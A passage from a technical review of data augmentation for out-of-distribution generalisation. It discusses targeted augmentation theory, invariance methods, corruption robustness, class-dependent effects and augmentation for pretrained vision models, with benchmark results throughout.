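$$\frac{\tau^2\gamma^2\|\beta_{\text{robust}}\|^2}{1+\gamma^2}\left(\frac1D+\frac{2(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{robust}})}{D(1+\gamma^2r)^2}\right).$$

Here $r$ is any number between 0 and 1 for which $D>2(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\log(4Dp_{\text{robust}})/(1-r)^2$. Randomising the spurious features drives their weights to zero, so the training environments have to cover only the robust directions. The proof shows that the average variation in each of these directions is then close to its true value $\tau^2$.

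**Theorem 3** combines the two bounds. When $\gamma^2>1$ and there are few robust attributes compared with the total, targeted augmentation beats no augmentation for every $D$ between

$$\frac{4\gamma^4}{(\gamma^2-1)^2}(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\log(2p_{\text{dom}})\quad\text{and}\quad p_{\text{dom}}-4(p_{\text{robust}}+2)\log(2p_{\text{dom}}).$$

**Theorem 4.** Randomising every environment-dependent feature gives an excess risk of exactly $\tau^2\gamma^2\|\beta_{\text{robust}}\|^2/(1+\gamma^2)$ for any number of environments. This is because the model gives all these features zero weight, so it learns nothing from the habitat.

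Gao and colleagues' simulations use $\gamma^2=10$, 5 robust attributes and 500 spurious ones. If we measure risk in units of $\tau^2\|\beta_{\text{robust}}\|^2$, the variance that the robust attributes contribute to the label, the theorems give the following excess risks:

| Training environments | No augmentation or generic augmentation | Targeted augmentation | All environment-dependent features randomised |
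|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | At least 0.82 | Theorem 2 does not apply | 0.91 |
| 250 | At least 0.46 | At most 0.03 | 0.91 |

The best linear model has a risk of 0.09 in these units, because its inputs are only noisy versions of the attributes. Randomising all environment-dependent features raises the total risk to 1, as if the model had no data on the habitat.

Theorem 3 covers only 240 to 311 environments in this setting because it relies on loose bounds. With 50 environments, the exact formula behind Theorem 2 gives an excess risk well below 0.01 for targeted augmentation. In simulations with 100,000 examples, the advantage of targeted augmentation was also large outside the proven range.

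With only 5,000 examples, generic augmentation helped too, because it kept the model from memorising individual examples through their noise features. Randomising everything also beat no augmentation when there were few environments, but the formulas imply that with unlimited data it is never better in this model.

Strictly speaking, none of these gains comes from a larger support, because the features are normally distributed, as in the linear model for LISA. The training environments do not cover all the possible combinations of environment attributes, and targeted augmentation adds the missing combinations that separate spurious attributes from robust ones.

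### Results on animals, tumours and bird calls

Gao and colleagues designed a targeted augmentation for each of three data sets.

- **iWildCam** contains photographs from wildlife cameras, with 243 cameras for training. The augmentation cuts out the animal and pastes it onto an empty background from a camera that has also photographed that species. This changes the trees but roughly keeps the habitat.
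- **Camelyon17** is the set of tumour patches from WILDS. The augmentation converts pixel values into estimated amounts of each dye, randomly scales and shifts these amounts, and converts them back. It changes the stain but keeps the shapes of the cells, which differ between hospitals partly because their patients have cancers at different stages.
- **BirdCalls** contains five-second recordings of 31 bird species, with nine microphones for training and three for testing. The augmentation pastes a call onto a recording without birds from the same region and varies the volume settings.

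The table gives the results in new environments. Macro F1 combines precision and recall into a score for each species and then averages the scores, so rare species count as much as common ones.

| Data set | No augmentation | Best other method | Targeted augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (macro F1) | 30.2% | 33.3% (RandAugment) | 36.5% |
| Camelyon17 (accuracy) | 65.2% | 75.3% (RandAugment) | 90.5% |
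| BirdCalls (macro F1) | 27.8% | 31.8% (random frequency filters) | 37.8% |

In 2023, the iWildCam and Camelyon17 scores were the best on those benchmarks. The other methods compared included LISA, which reached 73.6% on Camelyon17, and several that train for features that look alike across environments. Most of the latter did about as well as ordinary training or worse. The Camelyon17 score of 90.5% is also higher than the 82.9% that Koh and colleagues reached by adding one of the test hospital's own slides to the training set, although the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

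Gao and colleagues also tested whether keeping the habitat matters, by pasting animals onto backgrounds from *all* cameras and bird calls onto recordings from all regions. This made the inputs more varied, with elephants in Guatemala, for example, but macro F1 fell from 36.5% to 34.7% on iWildCam and from 37.8% to 33.7% on BirdCalls. On BirdCalls, the change made almost no difference for familiar microphones (75.6% and 76.0%).

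The wider versions still did much better than no augmentation and achieved more than half of the total gain on both data sets. The linear theory therefore underestimates the benefit of randomising everything, at least for these data. In the theory, randomising backgrounds cannot help the model recognise the animal because it learns the object features perfectly in any case, but in practice randomising them may well help.

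General regularisation does not easily explain the iWildCam result either. Earlier work had found that models fall on a straight line when their scores on new cameras are plotted against their scores on familiar ones. Generic augmentations improved both scores along this line, while targeted augmentation raised scores on new cameras above it.

The gains were smaller for CLIP, a much larger pretrained model. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned it with targeted augmentation, accuracy on Camelyon17 rose from 96.0% to 97.1% and macro F1 on iWildCam from 43.5% to 45.5%. Accuracy on Camelyon17 was already high, but the augmentation still removed about a quarter of the errors.

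### Why invariance methods need overlapping support

Another way to avoid spurious features is to compare the training environments without augmenting anything. Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, looks for a representation $\Phi$ and a classifier $w$ on top of it such that $w$ is optimal in every training environment at once:

$$w\in\operatorname*{argmin}_{\bar w}\ R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{for every training environment }e.$$

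If grass predicts cows in one environment but not in another, no single way of using grass is best in both, so IRM should discard it. A simpler variant, VREx, penalises differences in loss between environments.

*Invariance Principle Meets Vicinal Risk Minimization* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2024) argues that these methods fail when the features of different environments overlap too little. It builds on a result by Ahuja and colleagues that both IRM and ERM can fail at linear classification without such overlap.

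For example, let $s$ measure how cow-like an animal's shape is and $b$ how green the background is. Suppose that every training cow has $s=2$ and every training camel has $s=-2$, and that both animals appear with $b=1$ and $b=-1$ in both training environments. The rules "cow if $s>0$" and "cow if $s+b>0$" both make no errors, because the shapes differ so much that adding $b$ never changes the sign. Both rules are therefore optimal in every training environment, and IRM does not favour the first. If animals in a new environment are partly hidden, so that cows have $s=0.5$, the second rule classifies a cow on sand ($b=-1$) as a camel, since $0.5-1$ is negative.

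Augmentation can rule out the second rule in two ways. One is to vary the shape. Shifting $s$ by up to 1.6 creates cows on sand with $s=0.4$, which the rule gets wrong during training, but shifts of more than 2 would give some cows the shape of a camel, making their labels wrong. The other is to vary the background. If $b$ ranges from $-4$ to 4, any rule "cow if $s+kb>0$" that fits all the copies has $k$ below 0.5, small enough to be right in the new environment. In this example, varying the spurious feature widely works as well as varying the shape carefully, and it carries no risk of wrong labels.

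Zhu and colleagues do not try to tell the two kinds of feature apart. Their method, VIRM, adds random shifts to a network's learned features $z$ and keeps the label:

$$\tilde z=z+m\odot\xi,\qquad \xi\sim\mathcal N\big(0,\sigma^2(z)\big).$$

Each entry of $m$ is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so a shift changes most features but not all. A small network shared by all environments learns the size of the shifts $\sigma(z)$. The classifier must assign the shifted features to the original class, which is meant to keep the shifts from changing the label. This is called semantic augmentation because directions in feature space often correspond to meaningful changes, such as a new background. The aim is to spread out each environment's features until the environments overlap, and then apply the VREx penalty.

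On four image benchmarks, average accuracy was 63.8% with ERM, 64.6% with VREx and 67.1% with VIRM. The best other method scored 66.4%. Density plots for one class showed more overlap between environments after augmentation. But adding noise makes almost any two distributions overlap more, and Zhu and colleagues did not test on these benchmarks whether the overlap caused the gain, which regularisation could also explain.

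On the coloured digits, VIRM's random shifts in feature space did not help in the environment with reversed colours, where accuracy was 10.1% with and without them. Ilse and colleagues reached 74.1% on the same kind of test by changing the hue. The networks and tuning differed, but the contrast makes sense. The training digits already include all combinations of shape and colour, so a lack of overlap is not the problem, and the random shifts do not single out colour.

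### Where the prior knowledge comes from

Gao and colleagues relied on a good deal of outside information: outlines of the animals from existing detection software, a published table of how each dye absorbs light, and experts' labels of when and at what pitch each bird calls. They also needed to know which features were spurious. Such information may not exist for a new problem, and they suggest learning targeted augmentations from data as future work.

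Environment labels alone are probably not enough to decide which features to vary. Habitat and the number of trees both reveal which camera took a photograph, so a classifier that predicts the environment cannot be used to identify which of them is spurious. Pasting animals onto backgrounds from all cameras should make the camera harder to predict than restricting the backgrounds by species. Ilse and colleagues' method would therefore probably select the unrestricted backgrounds, although they led to worse results on new cameras.

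Akbar and colleagues suggest using every augmentation that leaves the outcome unchanged, hoping that some will vary spurious features. In their theory, this is no worse than ordinary training. The drop on PACS with all ten transformations seems to contradict this advice, even though most of them keep the label. One likely reason is that the theory is about error after the inputs have lost all connection to hidden causes, whereas people and horses in an unseen artistic style are still upright. Adding noise to the paleness of the soil was harmful for the same reason when only the doses changed.

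The training labels can sometimes replace outside knowledge. The rule for iWildCam uses only the record of which cameras photographed which species. Gao and colleagues compared it with a version that used the cameras' approximate locations to paste animals only within the same country, and the scores were nearly identical (36.5% and 36.7%). The rule is weakest for rare species. If only one camera has photographed a species, every copy has a background from that camera, and a model can still use the number of trees to predict the species.

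## How much of the gain comes from wider coverage

Wider coverage, regularisation, learned invariance and reweighting could each explain a gain in a new environment. To tell them apart, we need experiments in which they predict different results.

### Where the explanations disagree

If coverage is the cause, copies should help only where they resemble the new environment, and more data from the old environment should be a poor substitute. The rivals predict other things:

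- Regularisation should help on familiar and unfamiliar test data alike, largely regardless of what the copies look like.
- Learned invariance should extend beyond the kinds and strengths of change seen in training. A network built to ignore a change should also do as well without any altered copies.
- Reweighting should work just as well with repeated originals, as it often does for selective mixup. It cannot explain a gain when every image gets the same number of copies.

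### Exchange rates between copies and real data

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Data Are Augmentations Worth?*, measured augmentation by the number of extra real images that would give the same accuracy. They used CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10 but about 194,000 training images after cleaning. They trained small residual networks on subsets of different sizes, with and without augmentation, and fitted a curve to the accuracy in each case:

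$$f(x)=ax^{-c}+b.$$

Here $x$ is the number of images and $b$ is the accuracy that the curve approaches as $x$ grows. If $f_{\text{ref}}$ is the curve without augmentation and $f_{\text{aug}}$ the curve with it, the augmentation is worth

$$v(x)=f_{\text{ref}}^{-1}\big(f_{\text{aug}}(x)\big)-x$$

extra images. For example, a network trained on 48,000 images with random crops was as accurate as one trained on about 124,000 images without them. The crops were therefore worth 76,000 images, and the data set was in effect 2.6 times as large.

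The table gives this multiple for 48,000 original images and three test sets. CIFAR-10 differs only slightly from CINIC-10, mainly in how its creators processed the images. CIFAR-10-C contains CIFAR-10 images with noise, blur, artificial weather and other corruptions. TrivialAug applies a random operation from a list of 14.

| Augmentation | CINIC-10 (familiar) | CIFAR-10 (mild shift) | CIFAR-10-C (large shift) |
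|---|---|---|---|
| Left-right flips | 1.9 | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Random crops | 2.6 | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| Colour changes | 0.9 | 1.1 | 163 |
| Blur | 0.8 | 1.4 | No amount of real data is enough |
| Perspective changes | 2.5 | 4.3 | No amount of real data is enough |
| TrivialAug | 2.1 | 4.8 | No amount of real data is enough |

"No amount" means that accuracy with augmentation exceeded $b$, the limit of the unaugmented curve. This conclusion and all multiples above 4 rely on extrapolation, because the largest unaugmented training set had 192,000 images. The figure of 163 is best read as "very large".

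The type of change clearly matters. Blur reduced accuracy on familiar images but improved accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, which includes several kinds of blur, more than any amount of clean data did. Flips nearly doubled the effective size of the data on familiar images, but on corrupted images, training on 48,000 images with flips was only about as good as training on 30,000 without them. A general regulariser should have helped on both familiar and corrupted images. Wider coverage would explain why flips don't help against corruption, but not why they do harm.

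Geiping and colleagues also replaced each image with a single fixed blurred copy, which left the number of images and the class proportions unchanged. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was still higher than the estimated limit for clean data, which neither extra examples nor reweighting can explain.

They conclude that diverse augmentations broaden the support of the training data, and that the support of CIFAR-10 "appears to be well contained" in this broader support. But they inferred this from the accuracy and did not measure either support. The perspective changes show why this is a weakness, because most of the corruptions are not changes of viewpoint. Resampling the pixels does soften an image a little, so the copies with changed perspective may have covered blur by accident.

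### Gains that coverage cannot explain

Two other experiments by Geiping and colleagues support the rival explanations. They compared ordinary networks trained with random flips to three kinds of network designed to give the same prediction for an image and its mirror image. The ordinary networks did better on small and medium training sets, but the invariant ones caught up as the data grew. Invariance therefore explains only part of the benefit of flips when data are scarce.

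They also built a data set of ten classes, each consisting of one photograph at random angles. The task was to recognise the same photographs at other angles. Rotation cannot produce a crop, so the crops all fell outside the distribution of the test images. Training on them still reduced the error greatly, and it also helped when the test used rotations of different photographs.

Regularisation is a plausible cause. Random augmentation makes successive training steps more varied, which tends to lead the network to a flat minimum of the loss. Geiping and colleagues measured how far the weights could move before the loss reached 1. The distance was 11.4 without augmentation, 16.3 with flips and crops, and 20.1 when TrivialAug was added. It fell to 10.4 when every training step used the same four fixed copies of each image, so the randomness contributed to flatness. On familiar images, augmentations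 that led to flatter minima also had larger exchange rates, except for TrivialAug, which was one of the most useful against corruption. Flatness therefore seems to explain the gains on familiar data better than those on shifted data.

### Similarity between the copies and the test images

A better test of coverage needs a measure that does not depend on accuracy. Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, proposed one. They describe an image change $t$ by how much it moves an image's features on average,

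$$g(t)=\mathbb E_x\big[\varphi(t(x))-\varphi(x)\big],$$

where $\varphi(x)$ is the last hidden layer of a network trained with only standard augmentation. The minimal sample distance is then the distance from the average corruption $c$ to the nearest of many sampled augmentations $a$:

$$d=\min_{a}\big\|g(a)-\mathbb E_c[g(c)]\big\|.$$

Suppose a single feature describes each image, and motion blur shifts it by 10. An augmentation that always shifts it by 6 is at distance 4 from the blur. A broader augmentation shifts it by anything from −10 to 10. Its average shift is 0, which is 10 away from the blur, but its nearest sample is at distance 0. Like support, the measure therefore depends on whether the augmentation ever reaches the corruption, not on how often it does.

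Mintun and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 with each of the 512 combinations of nine basic transformations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between error and the distance between augmented and corrupted images in feature space was above 0.6, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Combinations that overlaid shifted copies of an image did better on motion blur, which looks similar. Brightness was an exception to the correlation, perhaps because it varies so much between ordinary images that the average features do not capture it.

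They also trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur and tested them on impulse noise. Error stayed low until almost none of the training copies contained impulse noise. Under the earlier guarantee, the test risk could be up to 100 times the training risk if only 1% of the training data resembled the test images, but the networks did far better than that.

#### Corruptions chosen to be different

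If augmentation helps mainly with changes similar to those used in training, methods that do well on the standard corruptions should do worse on others. To check this, Mintun and colleagues created 30 new corruptions and chose the ten least like those in ImageNet-C. They matched the new set's overall difficulty to ImageNet-C's for a network trained with standard augmentation, and fixed the selection procedure before seeing how other augmentations performed.

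| Augmentation | Error reduction on ImageNet-C | Error reduction on the new corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAugment (learned combinations of ordinary changes) | 3.1 points | 2.0 points |
| Style transfer from paintings | 5.7 points | 1.9 points |
| Patch Gaussian (noise in square patches) | 8.8 points | 1.1 points |
| AugMix (blends of several altered copies) | 8.9 points | 5.3 points |
| AugMix with DeepAugment (images altered inside a network) | 17.1 points | 9.4 points |

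Every augmentation method lost part of its advantage on the new corruptions. Patch Gaussian, the narrowest, lost nearly all of it, while AugMix kept about 60%. Robust models that did not rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent drop, so greater difficulty alone does not explain the losses.

Similarity may also explain some of the remaining gain. All the methods did much better on a corruption that adds dark specks, which resembles impulse noise although it was far away by the distance measure. Without this corruption and a checkerboard pattern, the error was 57.4% with standard augmentation, 57.3% with AutoAugment, 57.2% with Patch Gaussian and 54.3% with AugMix. Broad coverage, regularisation or learned invariance could each have produced AugMix's remaining gain.

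Style transfer does not fit the measure well, because its advantage shrank even though its copies look unlike any of the corruptions. Mintun and colleagues suggest that style transfer mainly helps with corruptions of fine texture, which were rarer in the new set.

### Do networks learn to ignore the changes?

Piratla and Shankar (2020), in *Untapped Potential of Data Augmentation*, treated clean and augmented images as two training environments. If a network has learned to ignore the alterations, a classifier should not be able to tell from its internal features which environment an image came from. They tested this with a linear classifier on networks trained with AugMix. The classifier was right 50% to 55% of the time on features from the last hidden layer, close to guessing, but 77% to 100% of the time on features from one layer earlier.

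They conclude that the networks handle clean and augmented images with partly separate features. However, the difference between these features had almost disappeared by the last hidden layer, which alone determines a network's prediction, so the networks may have learned to discard the alterations in their later layers.

Piratla and Shankar also fitted separate final classifiers to the clean and the augmented images and split their weights into a shared part and an environment-specific part. The specific part was 0.2 to 0.6 times as large as the shared part, but removing it from the trained networks made them worse on corrupted images.

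Their accuracy tests are clearer evidence against broad invariance. AugMix blends altered images with the original, and training used alterations of strength 3 on a scale of 10. The tests used the same types of alteration:

| Test images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.6% | 71.2% |
| Strength 3, blended with the original | 91.8% | 69.9% |
| Strength 3, not blended | 88.9% | 65.4% |
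| Strength 5, blended with the original | 90.1% | 66.8% |
| Strength 5, not blended | 87.0% | 61.4% |

Unblended images are at the edge of the training range, and those of strength 5 are beyond it. The coverage account predicts the drop at both, although stronger alterations also destroy information that any classifier would need. The drop at the edge is harder to reconcile with the impulse-noise experiment, in which a few similar copies were enough.

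### The hull of the training environments

Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Data for Training Cannot Ensure Out-of-distribution Generalization*, define coverage in terms of whole environments. The convex hull of the training environments contains every weighted mixture of their distributions, the same kind of mixture as in the bound for FIXED. The distance between two environments is measured by how well classifiers from a fixed set can tell them apart. A new environment is out-of-distribution if it is more than $\epsilon$ from every mixture, where $\epsilon$ is the largest distance between any two environments in the hull. An environment that was not in the training data is therefore not out-of-distribution if it lies within $\epsilon$ of some mixture.

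Their theorem bounds the risk in a new environment by the sum of the weighted training risks, a term for differences in labelling, and a distance term. The distance term is $2\epsilon$ inside the hull and $\delta+\epsilon$ outside it, where $\delta$ is the distance to the hull. Inside the hull, the bound is looser than necessary if the labelling rule is the same everywhere, because the risk on a mixture is then exactly the weighted average of the separate risks. For example, a model that is wrong on 4% of slides from one hospital and 10% from another is wrong on 7% of an equal mixture.

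Zhang, Luo and colleagues then tested whether more training data from the same environments reduces error in a new one:

- On MNIST digits rotated by 0 and 30 degrees, more data reduced the error at other angles, but the error levelled off at a higher value as the test angle moved away from the training angles.
- On CIFAR-10 photographs of birds and cats rotated by 0 and 60 degrees, more data helped at nearby angles. At large angles, the error sometimes rose as the training set grew. The same happened with strong blur.
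- On PACS, error on cartoons fell quickly as they added sketches and art paintings. For other combinations of environments, there and on DomainNet, it fell only slightly.

These results agree with the exchange rates, since more of the same data does little for a distant environment. But Zhang, Luo and colleagues did not measure whether the test environments lay inside the hull, and they acknowledge that unknown shifts are "not directly measurable in practice". The hull also does not explain the rotation results well. A mixture of photographs at 0 and 60 degrees contains none at 30 degrees, yet the networks handled photographs at that angle well.

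Their evidence that augmentation widens the hull is a single experiment on the rotated birds and cats. Random crops, flips and padding increased the error when there were few training images but reduced it when there were more, especially at 135 degrees. Whether wider coverage caused this improvement depends on the type of flip. A left-right flip turns a tilt of 60 degrees into the same tilt in the other direction, which is no closer to 135 degrees. An up-down flip turns it into a tilt of 120 degrees, which is close. Regularisation would explain the improvement with either type of flip.

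Pretraining on other photographs reduced the error more reliably, especially with small training sets. But at 135 degrees, the error still rose as more rotated images were added.

### Why coverage is hard to measure

Coverage itself is hard to measure in all these studies. The convex hull of the training examples is not a useful measure, because a new photograph almost never lies within it, even when it comes from the same environment. Counting the occupied parts of the space does not work either. If images varied along just 20 independent features and we divided each feature into ten ranges, there would be $10^{20}$ combinations. A hundred augmented copies of each of 50,000 images would reach at most one in 20 trillion of them.

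Researchers measure coverage by comparing image features, which requires deciding in advance which differences matter. The minimal sample distance represents each image change by its average effect, so we cannot use it to tell whether a particular test image has a close neighbour in the training data. If we instead infer coverage from good accuracy, as in the exchange-rate study, we can no longer test whether coverage explains the gain.

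### Classes that lose accuracy

Average accuracy can hide harm to individual classes. In *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent*, Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun (2022) trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with random crops that could keep as little as 8% of the picture. The crops improved average accuracy, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on barn spiders and from 62% to 40% on academic gowns. Accuracy also fell on a new task. When they reused the pretrained features to classify species, accuracy on one species dropped from 70% to 30%.

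Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, also helped some classes and hurt others. Cropping failed to improve 4.5% of the ImageNet classes and weight decay failed to improve 30.3%, by a statistical test at 95% confidence. Weight decay creates no new inputs, so regularisation alone can produce uneven effects across classes. In 2023, *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* examined whether methods like mixup also affect classes unevenly.

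In *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) found that imperfect labels exaggerated the harm that augmentation appears to do to some classes. Some ImageNet pictures show several objects, and some classes are nearly identical, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses". For the 50 worst-affected classes, strong cropping reduced accuracy by about 5 points with the original labels but only 1 point when any plausible label counted as correct. When plausible labels counted, accuracy on barn spiders was highest with the strongest cropping.

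The remaining harm has a simple explanation in terms of support. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel but still carry the label "car". Cropping therefore extends the support of the car class into that of the wheel class, and the network starts to call wheels cars. To help wheels, we should crop *cars* less. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this by using milder crops for the 50 classes that networks had begun to predict wrongly most often:

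| Cropping | All classes | 50 worst-affected classes |
|---|---|---|
| Strong for every class | 76.8% | 53.9% |
| Mild for every class | 74.7% | 59.1% |
| None for the classes that lose accuracy | 76.1% | 43.0% |
| Milder for the classes wrongly predicted | 76.7% | 56.3% |

Removing crops from the harmed classes made the harm much worse, as the overlap explanation predicts. This is good evidence that networks respond to where the augmented copies fall, even when the labels there are misleading.

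### Large pretrained models

The experiments on exchange rates, corruptions and hulls date from 2020 to 2023 and mostly used networks trained from scratch. Many current systems instead start from a model pretrained on a very large dataset, which may already cover the environments that augmentation is meant to add.

In *You Don't Need Domain-Specific Data Augmentations When Scaling Self-Supervised Learning*, Moutakanni, Oquab and colleagues (2024) studied this question with DINOv2, an image model trained without labels. It learns by giving similar representations to different crops of the same image. In the standard method, each crop also gets its own random colour changes, blur and flips, so the model has to ignore them. In a version called Shared, all crops of an image get the same changes, which widens the data as before but does not force the model to ignore the changes.

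The models were pretrained on ImageNet-22k and tested on kinds of images that were not in the pretraining data. Satellite scores are accuracies, and chest X-ray scores are areas under the curve, multiplied by 100.

| Test set | Standard | Shared | Crops and resizing only | Crops only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FireRisk (satellite) | 59.0 | 60.8 | 60.7 | 60.9 |
| RESISC (satellite) | 91.9 | 91.6 | 91.1 | 92.3 |
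| MIMIC (X-ray) | 75.3 | 75.8 | 75.8 | 75.5 |
| CheXpert (X-ray) | 83.3 | 85.6 | 84.1 | 83.0 |
| VinDr (X-ray) | 80.0 | 81.0 | 80.8 | 82.5 |
| NIH-14 (X-ray) | 72.5 | 74.4 | 73.7 | 74.2 |

The standard method differs from Shared only in forcing invariance, and five of its six scores were lower. Using the wider data in Shared, instead of only crops and resizing, added between 0 and 1.5 points. Wider coverage therefore helped slightly and forced invariance mostly hurt, though the differences are small. On familiar ImageNet images, the standard method still did somewhat better than Shared. Crops alone reached 84.0% there, whereas removing a single augmentation from older methods could lower the score by 10 points or more.

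Coverage seems to matter during pretraining too. *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reports that CLIP models trained on more varied environments did better in an unseen one. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) cites a study in which CLIP, retrained only on natural images, did about as well in unfamiliar environments as models trained on ImageNet. Much of CLIP's robustness may come from having seen images similar to the test images. But in the experiments with varied environments, models that had seen some classes in the test environment often did slightly worse there than models that had never seen that environment, which coverage does not explain.

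In 2026 studies, the benefit of simple augmentation during fine-tuning depends mainly on how many labelled examples are available. *PhaseCLIP* (2026) reports that crops and flips added up to 7.1 points with one satellite image per class and up to 8.7 points with four. With the largest training sets, they added almost nothing and occasionally reduced performance slightly. In *Closed-Form Linear-Probe Dataset Distillation for Pre-trained Vision Models* (2026), cropping and noise raised accuracy from 87.9% to 89.2% for a classifier trained on DINOv2 features from one synthetic image per class. These gains were measured on familiar kinds of image, so they reflect the value of extra examples more than coverage of new environments.

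Stronger augmentation can lower performance. *Self-supervised Pretraining of Cell Segmentation Models* (2026) describes fine-tuning with little more than 5% changes in brightness, because stronger augmentation gave worse results on both validation images and data sets not used for fine-tuning. For language models, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that randomly swapping, inserting or deleting words often reduces performance.

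Augmentation remains a leading way to handle corrupted images, according to *Suppress and Diversify* (2026). For other shifts, generic augmentation during fine-tuning often gives poor results because it doesn't match the shift, according to *D-GAP* (2025). Targeted augmentation that does match the shift can still help, as the small gains for CLIP on tumour patches and wildlife photographs showed.
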